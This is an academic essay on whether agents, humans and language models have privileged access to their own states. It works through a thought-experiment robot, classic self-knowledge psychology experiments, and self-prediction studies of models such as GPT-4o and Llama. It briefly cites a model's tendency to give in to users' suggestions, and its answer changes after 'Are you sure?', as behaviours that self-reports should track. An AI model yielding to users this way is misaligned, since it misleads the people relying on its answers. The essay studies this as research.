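Belinda Li, a researcher at MIT, writes in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) that a model has privileged access to itself if its descriptions of itself are more faithful than those another model could give, when both have equivalent resources for training and for answering and both can see the first model's inputs and outputs. By faithful she means that the descriptions match the model's behaviour or mechanisms, and that a change in one brings a change in the other. For example, a medical model that gives in to users' suggestions should report doing so, and should stop reporting it once training has removed this tendency.

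The two definitions treat expertise differently. Suppose the robot's motors whine slightly on jumpy days, and a mechanic spends a month learning to hear it. She can then tell the day's setting in a moment. Song and colleagues could exclude her as someone with special knowledge. Li's definition counts her month as training and requires that the robot be given the equivalent. That seems fairer, but it also requires counting whatever it took to build the robot's own ability to read its register.

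Other definitions limit what the outsider may see. Aoki and colleagues say that a model has "strict" privileged access to a quantity if the model can reliably recover that quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly compares the model with an outsider who analyses only its external behaviour.

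| Definition | What the agent must do | Who it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* | Describe a state accurately because of that state | Nobody |
| Aoki and colleagues | Access a quantity that its internal states encode | An observer with only its input and output texts |
| Song and colleagues | Be more reliable about its internal states | Any third party without special knowledge, at equal or lower computational cost |
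| Li | Describe itself more faithfully | Another model with equivalent training and computation |

### The premises

The case for privileged access in a bounded agent can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Finding out about a mechanism uses up time, observations and computation.
2. Some of an agent's states are already present inside it as signals it can read, while an outsider has to infer them from behaviour.
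3. These signals come in a form that other parts of the agent can use.
4. The agent observes itself more often than anyone else does.
5. Therefore, for some states, the agent can be more reliable about itself than a third party who spends no more.

Premise 1 holds for anything with limited resources, and premise 4 usually holds. Premises 2 and 3 depend on how a system is built, so they have to be checked for each system and each kind of state. They are true of the carrying robot only because its builders ran a wire from the register to the planner and stored what the setting means. People have evolved some signals of this kind, such as the copies of motor commands that help them tell their own touch from someone else's.

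Researchers disagree about whether language models meet premises 2 and 3. Li expects that they often will, because a model works directly with its own computations, whereas an outside explainer has only what it is given. The explainer must also learn how the model encodes information, while the model can reuse the mechanisms it already has for understanding language.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives reasons to doubt this. For most of its training, a language model predicts text that others wrote, so it would gain little from reading its own states. Each kind of state might also need a separate mechanism to read it. In the essay's hypothetical example, engineers occasionally copy a model's internal activity from one position in a text to the next and train the model to count the copies. The model would probably learn to count them well, but there is no clear reason to expect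 it to improve at any other introspective task.

### What a newcomer can work out about the robot

Suppose a newcomer knows the robot's two drop rates, 80% on jumpy days and 10% on calm ones, but doesn't know which kind of day it is. The planner can find out in one step by reading the register. The newcomer starts at even odds and has to wait for the robot to go into the workshop before getting any evidence.

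As with the robot's log, one drop makes the odds 8 to 1 that today is jumpy, so she is 89% sure. A second drop makes them 64 to 1, and she is 98% sure. A trip without a drop makes the odds 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, that today is calm, so she is 82% sure of that, and a second such trip makes her 95% sure. A drop on one trip and none on the other would leave her only 64% sure that today is jumpy.

The next table gives the share of days on which her best guess would be right.

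| Noisy trips she has watched today | Chance that her best guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 88.5% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 8 | 99% |

She would need eight noisy trips to match the planner's wire if it were right 99% of the time. On a jumpy day, she would usually have seen about six loads hit the floor by then. The next morning, the random routine chooses a new setting and she is back to 50%. If it chose a new setting before every trip, she could never do better than 50% in advance, however long she had known the robot.

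The newcomer's calculations are easy, and she spends nearly all of her effort waiting and watching. Song and colleagues include only computation in the budget. This makes little difference with a language model, since an outsider who wants another observation usually has to run the model again. With robots and people, the budget should also include observations and waiting time. Otherwise, the newcomer's eight trips would add almost nothing to it.

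The robot has much less of an advantage in knowing its standing dispositions. The register holds the setting "jumpy" but not the number 0.8. The builders measured the drop rates and stored them in the planner. Without those stored rates, the planner would have to estimate them by counting drops, which an outside observer could also do. By recording the first noisy trip on each of 400 days, either the robot or the janitor could estimate the overall drop rate of 45% with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

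The wire would help a little with the two separate rates, because the robot could sort its trips into jumpy and calm days without guessing. But an outsider can spread the work of learning a disposition over all the days on which it stays the same, whereas what she learns about today's setting is useless tomorrow.

### Direct and indirect access

The wire and the log lie near opposite ends of a scale that Kammerer and Frankish use to compare possible forms of introspection. At the *direct* end, a state immediately causes, or even makes up, its own representation, much as temperature acts on the mercury in a thermometer. At the *indirect* end, many steps separate the state from its representation, as they do the air outside from the pixels of a weather app.

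They illustrate the indirect end with an imaginary person who cannot detect her emotions from within. An unconscious system in her brain monitors her behaviour and its effects on others. When she raises her voice, gestures quickly and frightens people, the system makes her see the colour red, so she learns she is angry. Some theories hold that people understand themselves with the same abilities they use to understand others. These theories can fall at either end, depending on whether those abilities draw on the person's inner states or only her behaviour.

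Premise 2 is easiest to defend for direct access, because an outsider might get the same evidence at any step between a state and its representation. Bystanders can hear the raised voice, and anyone can read the sleeper's thermometer. But directness does not guarantee accuracy, as the robot with the 80% wire shows. Kammerer and Frankish mention accuracy, speed and use of resources as other ways introspective systems could differ. An indirect method also does not always make access public. If the robot inferred a jumpy setting from heat inside its sealed case, an outsider would have to open the case to make the same inference.

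### Outsiders with better tools

Premise 2, that an outsider has to infer the agent's states from behaviour, is false for an outsider with a *probe*, a device or program that reads internal states. If an engineer clips a probe to the register and it works as fast as the planner's wire, she can read today's setting as well as the planner can, so the robot keeps an advantage only over people without such a probe.

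Song and colleagues count it as introspection if a model can obtain something from its own internal configuration that an outsider could get only through laborious probing. Whether a case qualifies therefore depends on how much work the probing takes. Reading a single register takes little. But a neural network may spread the same information over thousands of values, and the outsider would have to collect many labelled examples to learn which pattern to look for.

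An outside observer may be able to predict an agent's internal state without looking inside it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which language models predicted labels that experimenters had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. Similarly, if the weather set the robot's register, anyone who could see the weather would know whether the robot was jumpy that day.

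Source code helps the outsider learn about dispositions more than current states. From the robot's program she could learn both drop rates and that a random routine sets the register each morning, but not today's setting. If the routine used a formula and a starting number she knew, she could calculate the setting, though the robot would not need to do that calculation.

*Copies* are a harder case. Testing a second robot of the same model doesn't reveal today's setting on the first, because each robot has its own register. But a copy of a language model that receives the same text will normally go through the same computation. If the original answers a question about itself by running through what it would do, anyone with the copy can do that with the same amount of computation.

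Singh and colleagues say that such self-simulation gives a model privileged access, because an outside observer could not recover the simulated answer from the prompt. Li intends her definition to exclude self-simulation, because the second model could run the same simulation. They are imagining outsiders with different tools. A company that owns the model can run copies of it, but a customer who sees only the finished answers cannot.

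The conclusion compares an agent with an outsider that uses the same amount of computation, so an outsider that does better with a larger computer does not refute it. But few laboratories that study a model will limit themselves to the computation the model uses to describe itself. The conclusion gives these laboratories reason to expect that self-reports will take little computation, but not that self-reports will be better than what the laboratories could learn by using more.

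### Signals that reach nothing useful

An agent can contain a signal and be unable to use it. In the robot's original design, only the grip controller read the register, so the planner had less information about the day's setting than the newcomer had after one trip. Some evidence about language models has the same problem. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a probe on a model's own internal states predicts the model's correctness better than the best probe on some other model's states. If it does, the first model contains information that the other lacks. But the engineer reads the probe, and the model might have no way to use that information.

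A state can also affect a report without any part of the system reading that state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls this *first-order leakage*. If experimenters disturb a model's activity, the disturbance may push the model towards certain words, which may happen to describe the disturbance correctly. Similarly, suppose the robot's register draws extra current on jumpy days, and this makes a faulty warning light come on. The light is accurate, but no part of the robot used the setting to work out what to display. In *second-order access*, one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another, so the report both results from a change in that state and represents the change.

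Reliability alone does not distinguish leakage from reading. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activity passes a threshold. The rule could be right nearly every time and use little compute. They therefore treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection in a strong sense, which also requires the system to represent its state *as* its state. They compare this with *reflection* in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them.

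*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes examining the model's internals instead, to see whether its decisions and its reports about them share computational structure. The rewired robot would plausibly pass this test, because its grip and its planner both depend on the register.

Self-control requires the signal to reach something that can use it. The warning light would be enough for accurate reports, but the planner could not use it to choose a route. So premise 3 is the one to check when the agent is supposed to act on what it knows. Premise 3 can also fail in the other direction, if the planner can use the setting but cannot report it.

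### Is one bit of self-knowledge trivial?

Under Song and colleagues' definition, a model could count as introspecting if it had a shortcut to the value of one of its artificial neurons. They acknowledge this problem and suggest amending the definition to exclude states that are too "low-level".

The planner can choose a better route by reading the robot's register, even though the register holds only a single bit and so might seem to fall under the same ban. The robot could also have excellent access to a bit that controls the colour of a light behind a maintenance panel, but that bit would be useless to the planner. A restriction based on what the state does therefore seems better than one based on how small it is.

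Trivial states can still be useful in experiments. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report low-level signals because it is easy to verify which internal causes those reports depend on. Success at such a task is evidence that a model can read that signal, but we would need a further argument to conclude that it can read its own motives.

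### Observing oneself more often

Premise 4 is doubtful for many machines. A factory may record everything its robots do while the robots store nothing. A chatbot may start each conversation with no record of the others, while the company that runs it may have millions of transcripts, and so far more data on how the chatbot usually behaves.

Even where the premise of frequent self-observation is true, it supports a weaker conclusion than the other premises do. The agent gets more evidence about itself than an outsider does, and it collects this evidence as a by-product of acting, whereas an outsider has to make an effort. This advantage disappears when the agent shares its records, and it does not depend on any special way of knowing oneself. It may be enough to explain why people are often good judges of their own habits.

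### Choosing the third party

Whether an agent has privileged access depends on which outsider it is compared with. The robot has privileged access compared with a newcomer before the first trip, but not compared with an engineer whose clip is as fast as the wire. Both comparisons are valid, so a claim about privileged access is incomplete unless it specifies the outsider.

Singh and colleagues make this point about models that experimenters had trained to give particular weights to a product's features and then asked to report those weights. An observer who sees one conversation could not work out the weights, but one who can ask for many choices could estimate them from the model's behaviour, as the experimenters did. The models therefore have privileged access compared with the first observer but perhaps not the second.

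In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the outsider is another model, sometimes a generally stronger one, that sees only the first model's inputs and outputs. The paper acknowledges that models that write out a reasoning trace before answering may owe part of their advantage to that trace, which the outsider doesn't see but could be shown. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains a second model on exactly the data about the target model that the target itself receives, so if the target does better, the reason cannot be that it had more data.

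### Knowing oneself better than one knows others

The argument compares an agent's knowledge of itself with another observer's knowledge of that agent. If *r*(X, Y) is how reliable X is about Y's states, the argument concerns whether *r*(A, A) is greater than *r*(B, A). When people say that someone knows herself best, they often mean that she knows herself better than she knows other people, which compares *r*(A, A) with *r*(A, B).

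An agent can know itself better than it knows others simply because it is easier to predict than they are. Suppose a second robot drops its load on 50% of noisy trips on jumpy days and 40% on calm days. An observer can learn very little about its setting from one trip. If the first robot has no wire and watches one trip of its own and one of the second robot's, it will guess its own setting correctly 85% of the time and the second robot's 55% of the time. A newcomer who watched the same two trips would guess both settings equally well.

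Differences between models can mislead experimenters who test for introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that if two models learned from different data or have different built-in tendencies, one may predict its own outputs better than the other's without introspecting.

An agent can also have privileged access to itself and know someone else better than it knows itself. If the first robot's wire reports its setting correctly 90% of the time, and a lamp on the second robot's chest always shows that robot's setting correctly, the first robot knows the second's setting better than its own. It still knows its own setting better than a newcomer would after two trips. Similarly, a mother may be better placed than anyone else to know that she is tired, yet notice tiredness in her child before she notices it in herself.

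## Do people know their own workings better than observers do?

Whether a person has privileged access to herself depends on which signals are inside her and where they go. Nobody can yet trace those signals as an engineer could trace the wire from the carrying robot's register to its planner, so psychologists compare what people say about themselves with what observers say about them. Philosophers disagree about what such comparisons should show. Some think people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about anyone else's, while others think each person has an inner mechanism for detecting her own mental states.

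### Interpreting oneself

Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people find out about themselves by the same methods they use on others, mainly by noticing what they say and do. He thought any difference was one of degree. A woman has more evidence about herself than her neighbour does because she is present at everything she does, but a neighbour with the same evidence would know her equally well. On this account, she resembles the robot without its wire but with a long log of its past trips.

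The psychologist Alison Gopnik defended a similar view in 1993 with evidence from children. In one kind of experiment, a child sees a sweet box, expects sweets and finds pencils inside. Asked what another child will think is in the closed box, three-year-olds tend to say pencils. They also tend to say that they had expected pencils themselves, although they had expected sweets. Children stop making both mistakes at about the same age. Gopnik concluded that children develop a theory of how minds work and apply it to themselves as well as to others. In her view, adults have so much practice with the theory that its results feel like direct observation, much as a chess master seems to just see that a king is in danger.

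However, the experiment tests whether the child can report a belief she no longer holds. She might have direct access to what she believes now and still have to reconstruct what she believed before.

Peter Carruthers has developed the most detailed version of this view. According to his self-interpretation theory, people read their own minds with the same faculty they use to read other people's, and this faculty has no direct access to beliefs or decisions. It infers them from what a person perceives, which includes her inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings as well as her behaviour and surroundings. Someone who silently says "not him again" can infer that she is annoyed, as a friend could if she said it aloud. Schwengerer (2018), in *Self-Knowledge in a Predictive Processing Framework*, notes that even Carruthers grants people a minimal privilege, because they are better placed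 than others to observe themselves.

### Monitoring oneself

David Armstrong argued in 1968 that introspection is the brain scanning itself. On his view, a mental state causes a person to believe she is in that state, much as a tree in front of her causes her to believe there is a tree. Like any causal process, this can go wrong, so Armstrong did not think people are infallible about their own minds.

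In 2003, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people have a monitor for their own mental states. If a person believes that it is raining, the monitor copies the content of this belief and adds "I believe that" to the front. She doesn't have to observe her behaviour or apply a theory of minds. The monitor works like the robot's wire, but Nichols and Stich use it only to explain how people *detect* their mental states. They think people explain and predict those states using the same knowledge of psychology that they apply to others.

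| | Self-interpretation predicts | An inner monitor predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about oneself | They occur when the evidence misleads, and resemble mistakes about others | They occur when the monitor fails, or when the question is outside its range |
| Child development | The ability to read one's own mind and the ability to read others' develop together | One can develop before the other |
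| Brain damage and disorders | Losing one ability impairs the other | A person can lose one and keep the other |
| Observers with all the same evidence | They do as well as the person herself | They do worse on her current states |

Observers can't have all the evidence a person has about themselves, because they can't hear that person's inner speech. Carruthers also objects that if people sometimes monitor themselves and sometimes interpret themselves, they should be able to feel the difference, and they apparently can't.

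Schwengerer develops a suggestion by Jakob Hohwy that combines elements of both views. The brain keeps one set of predictions about the world and another about its own experiences. Someone who switches on a lamp may correctly predict a bright light but find it more dazzling than she expected, and her brain then corrects its predictions about her experiences. The brain is inferring its own states, as Carruthers would expect, but from signals that no observer receives.

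### Nisbett and Wilson's observers

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked whether people can report the causes of what they do. In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of them chosen to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, the pair "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%.

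Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third said they probably had. Their reports did not match the pairs' actual effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, while for others many more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

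But students who denied the influence were sometimes right. If a pair raised the rate of "Tide" answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who learned the pair and said "Tide" would have said it anyway.

Nisbett and Wilson also described the experiment to observers and asked them how likely each pair was to affect each answer. The observers' estimates were positively correlated with the students' reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects. The observers knew the experiment only from a description, but they did about as well as the students.

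Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were judging which causes sounded plausible. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties. On this account, his only advantage over an observer is that he can quickly check that his worst enemies weren't there.

### When a tie is informative

Suppose that neither the robot nor a newcomer can read the register, and neither has seen a trip today. Each will guess the setting correctly half the time. This tie shows that the robot lacks access to today's setting, but we can't infer anything from it about tasks the robot does well. After seeing four noisy trips, both could be right 96% of the time. This second tie is more informative because it shows that public evidence is enough for a good answer, so the robot's accuracy isn't evidence of a wire.

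Students and observers did equally badly in the word experiment. This counts against privileged access to the influence of word pairs, but people might still have privileged access to influences that they report correctly. The similarity of their mistakes is stronger evidence than the tie that students and observers used the same method, just as two pupils who give the same wrong answers on a test probably learned from the same bad notes.

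Nisbett and Wilson also report a study by Nisbett and Bellows that produced both kinds of tie. Women read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. Five facts differed between versions of the file, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file said how such facts would affect their own ratings. The table gives the correlations.

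| Quality | Readers' reports with real effects | Readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

For intelligence, the observers' predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, slightly higher than the readers'. Most people know that good academic results suggest intelligence, so the readers could have been right without introspection. This doesn't show that they lacked it, because a correlation of 0.98 leaves almost no room for anyone to do better.

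The low correlations are also weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they seem. Each is based on only five facts, and by a standard formula an observed correlation of 0.11 across five points is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.90. The study also compared averages across readers. If the applicant's good looks made one reader like her more and another like her less, both could report this correctly even though the average effect was zero.

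Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose their stimuli largely because they expected people to be wrong about the effects, but add that their own guesses were no better than their participants'. They accept that a person knows her sensations and the focus of her attention, and knows more than observers do about her emotions and plans. But they doubt that she has access to the *processes* that produce her judgements. They propose that a correct report should count as awareness of such a process only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation. That standard is close to the one for privileged access.

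### Choice blindness

People can also be wrong about which option they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of female faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, gave participants the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants failed to notice conspicuous swaps and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, giving a false explanation without meaning to deceive.

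Hall (2010) used the same trick with tastes and smells. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple with bitter grapefruit, or the smell of mango with that of the aniseed drink Pernod, people noticed no more than half of the swaps.

The false explanations closely resemble those given for real choices. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) compared the words people used to explain real and swapped choices, and found very few differences. The British Psychological Society reported that the explanations were also similar in emotion, detail and confidence, and that later interviews suggested participants hadn't merely been too embarrassed to mention the swap.

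Fluency and confidence are therefore poor signs that an explanation is correct. The experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about unswapped choices, because nobody knew the real reasons for those. The experimenters also asked participants why they had made a choice but didn't test how well observers could identify the cause, so the results measure people's accuracy but not their advantage over observers. Someone who had watched the participant point at a face would at least have known which one he picked.

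A participant who says he likes the woman's smile may really like it as he looks at the photograph. If so, he is reporting his current feeling correctly but is wrong that it caused his earlier choice.

### Personality traits

Friends' judgments compare better with people's own when the question is about a lasting trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared 165 people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by four friends and up to four strangers. She expected people to judge themselves best on traits that are hard to see from outside, and others to judge them best on traits that carry praise or blame. Her results fitted this pattern. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, while friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Even strangers judged extraversion about as well as anyone.

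Simple vanity does not explain why friends did better. In Vazire's account for the Association for Psychological Science, people close to the participants often rated them *more* favourably than the participants rated themselves, but still gave higher ratings to those who really were more intelligent or attractive. Self-ratings of these qualities were almost unrelated to reality, because some people overestimated themselves and others did the opposite. In her essay in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire explains that people have so much at stake in judging their own personalities that their motives distort their views in different directions.

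Other people are often better at predicting behaviour too. *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, part of a W. W. Norton textbook, describes a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues that covered traits such as assertiveness and talkativeness. In nearly every comparison, acquaintances predicted people's behaviour better than the people themselves did. Vazire concluded in a project report that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

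In these studies, each side had information the other lacked. A friend may have watched someone for years and can compare her with many other people, but has not felt her worries. The number of judges also matters, because averaging four friends' ratings cancels some of their individual errors, while a single self-rating has no others to be averaged with.

Some standing beliefs resemble traits in this respect. Schwengerer quotes a case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in which an academic sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions show that she does not really believe it. A colleague on the hiring committee might discover this before she does.

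### People who could say how they chose

Recent experiments on everyday choices give more support to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave each participant 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and whether they had used shortcuts such as judging by a single attribute. The experimenters told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

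To check the reports, Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to each person's choices. In the standard model, which weighs all the attributes together, the value of an option is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

where each *x* is the option's score on an attribute and each *w* is the weight the person gives it. The option with the higher value is the more likely choice. Simpler models represent the shortcuts, for example by setting all the weights but one to zero. Earlier research had assumed that everyone chose in the standard way, but only about 40% of these participants did.

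The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, so they could get a near-perfect score by naming it. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported, for every shortcut, whether they had used it, compared with about 17% by chance. A group of 147 decision scientists who heard about the home studies had expected an average correlation of only 0.44.

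Morris and colleagues then paired new participants with people from the earlier studies. These observers saw all 100 of their partner's choices, answered the same questions about how the partner had chosen, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were 0.17 lower for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32). They were also less likely to identify the right combination of shortcuts. Both groups were judging what caused a series of choices, and observers had the same *public* information as the people who made them.

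The computer estimated the weights from the same choices the observers used, so the choices contained more information than the observers got out of them. The participants had an advantage over people who could not do that analysis in their heads, which is an advantage of the kind the argument about bounded agents predicts. It disappears against an observer with enough computing power. In this study that was guaranteed, because the computer's estimate was the standard of accuracy.

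The participants might also have relied on private knowledge that has little to do with introspection. Someone who already knows that she hates small homes could report a high weight for size without remembering how she chose. Morris and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their partners did no better. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not rule out the explanation, and suggest testing whether people can report the effect of a subtle visual cue that changes their choices in a way they would not expect.

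These results need not contradict Nisbett and Wilson. A participant who thought "too much traffic" while looking at a home could remember that thought later, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have access to their thoughts. By contrast, people memorising "ocean–moon" had no reason to think about detergent. Attribute tables also make the possible causes unusually easy to notice. Morris and colleagues warn that people may know less about their choices when the relevant attributes are not laid out this way.

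### Which premises the human evidence supports

None of these experiments tested whether people know a *current state* of their own, such as a pain or a passing worry, better than observers with equal information do. Yet premises 2 and 3, which require that people have internal signals and can use them, are most plausible for current states. Nisbett and Wilson grant this without testing it. Vazire's result on anxiety supports it indirectly, because people rating their own anxiety can draw on the many times they felt anxious and didn't show it.

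For the *causes of behaviour*, much depends on premise 3, that the signal comes in a form that other parts of the agent can use. The word pairs changed the students' answers, so they must have left some trace in the students' brains, but the students could not use that trace to explain their answers. Similarly, in the robot's original design, only the grip controller could read the register. Causes that a person thinks about while choosing seem easier to report, at least soon afterwards.

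Premise 4 is true of *standing dispositions*, but it gives people less of an advantage than one might expect. People observe themselves more often than anyone else does, yet they judge their own intelligence less accurately than their friends do. Extra observations help little when a person has a motive to misread them or doesn't know how others would behave in her place.

The evidence on premise 1, that finding out uses resources, is limited. Morris and colleagues made observers look at each pair of options for at least seven seconds, or nearly 12 minutes over 100 choices. The original participants had to spend at least as long choosing, but they gained self-knowledge as a by-product. Nobody measured how much thinking either group did.

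The premises can be true whichever theory of self-knowledge is right. An inner monitor would give people a signal that observers lack, and so does the inner speech that Carruthers says people interpret. The people who reported their weights accurately may have been monitoring their decisions or remembering what they had said to themselves while choosing, and the experiments don't show which.

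## Tests of privileged access in language models

Researchers can come close to copying a language model and testing whether the copy judges the original as well as the original judges itself, which psychologists can't do with a person. They can train a second model on the first one's behaviour, compare models that differ only in their random starting point, and record or alter a model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

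### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

The basic test uses two models, A and B. Researchers *fine-tune* (further train) both models on the same examples of A's behaviour. Both then predict how A will respond to new prompts. If the examples are their only source of information about A, they should do about equally well. If A does better, it may be using information about itself that B lacks.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. One question gave the model an unfinished sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers asked about properties like this because a model asked for the continuation itself could simply produce it. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.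 The researchers trained them on 30,000 examples, then tested them on the same properties with questions from new datasets.

Before training, the models were about as accurate as if they had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The next table compares its predictions with Llama's.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Llama 70B's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
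|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

Binder and colleagues also checked whether the predictions had the right probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When predicting the second letter of its answer, it should give "a" a 70% probability. The training examples included only each model's most likely answer, so they contained no information about these percentages. On a task of this kind, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 points to 8.7, while cross-prediction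 training cut it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This also changed some of its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, so they must have depended on something that changed along with its behaviour. The carrying robot would fail this test, because if a mechanic loosened its grip, its planner would keep using the old drop rates until someone measured them again. The experiment had no second model predicting GPT-4o's answers, so it doesn't measure an advantage over an outsider.

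### Where the advantage disappeared

The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story they would write or the length of their own response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its response by working out the response internally and then identifying the property. This would explain the failures, since a model can work out one word before it answers but probably not a whole review.

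The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Self-prediction training also did not clearly improve the models' results on most other tests of self-knowledge, or help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

*Would this change your answer?* reports a similar tie in smaller models. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Both kinds of training improved accuracy considerably, but the model trained on its own behaviour did no better than the one trained on the other's. An outsider can learn a standing disposition, such as a tendency to give in to users, from enough examples. Examples help less in predicting the next word of a particular sentence,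 because that word may depend on what the model happens to know about a topic, such as mountains.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, even when self-prediction succeeds, anyone who wants to know how a model would finish a sentence can give it the sentence instead. This takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict itself. At the setting the researchers used, it should give the right answer nearly every time, whereas Llama's self-predictions were right 48.5% of the time. Song and colleagues define privileged access by comparing reliability at equal computation, and they count prompting the model as something a third party can do. By their definition, Llama has privileged access compared with GPT-4o but not compared with a customer who can run Llama. They nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access.

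### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A and B may also differ in ways unrelated to self-knowledge. Suppose Ann and Bea both predict how Ann would complete "For breakfast I had". Ann says the first food that comes to mind, which is toast, and Bea, who grew up in another country, says rice. Ann will usually be right, but so will her twin sister, who ate the same breakfasts. Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data, so Llama could likewise predict itself better just because its first guess is a typical Llama answer. Testing the models in both directions doesn't remove this problem.

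*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) addresses this problem by including some models that differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. None had extra training in self-prediction.

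For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers measured a model's preference in two ways. The *direct* measure compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. For the *prompted* measure, they asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's prompted answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match a near-twin's direct preferences.

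One model's prompted answers matched another's direct preferences somewhat better when the two models were more alike, but there was no further gain when the two were the same model. The researchers found the same pattern when models chose between two possible next words in Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Self-knowledge should have been easiest to detect with the random strings, because there was no correct answer on which all the models could agree.

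This comparison is fairer than the one between Llama and GPT-4o, but the test had little power to find a small advantage. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. If prompted answers depend so little on any model's sentence probabilities, it would be hard to detect a slightly stronger dependence on the model's own probabilities. The result is good evidence that these models don't read their own probabilities when asked about grammar, but it doesn't rule out that training could teach them to. The researchers also accept that larger, closed models might do better.

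### Clues in the text

Song and colleagues' experiments on temperature, the randomness setting, show how a model's use of evidence available to others can be mistaken for self-knowledge. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. Each sentence was about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures).

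The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often when writing about imaginary creatures. The models seem to have based their reports on how wild the sentence was.

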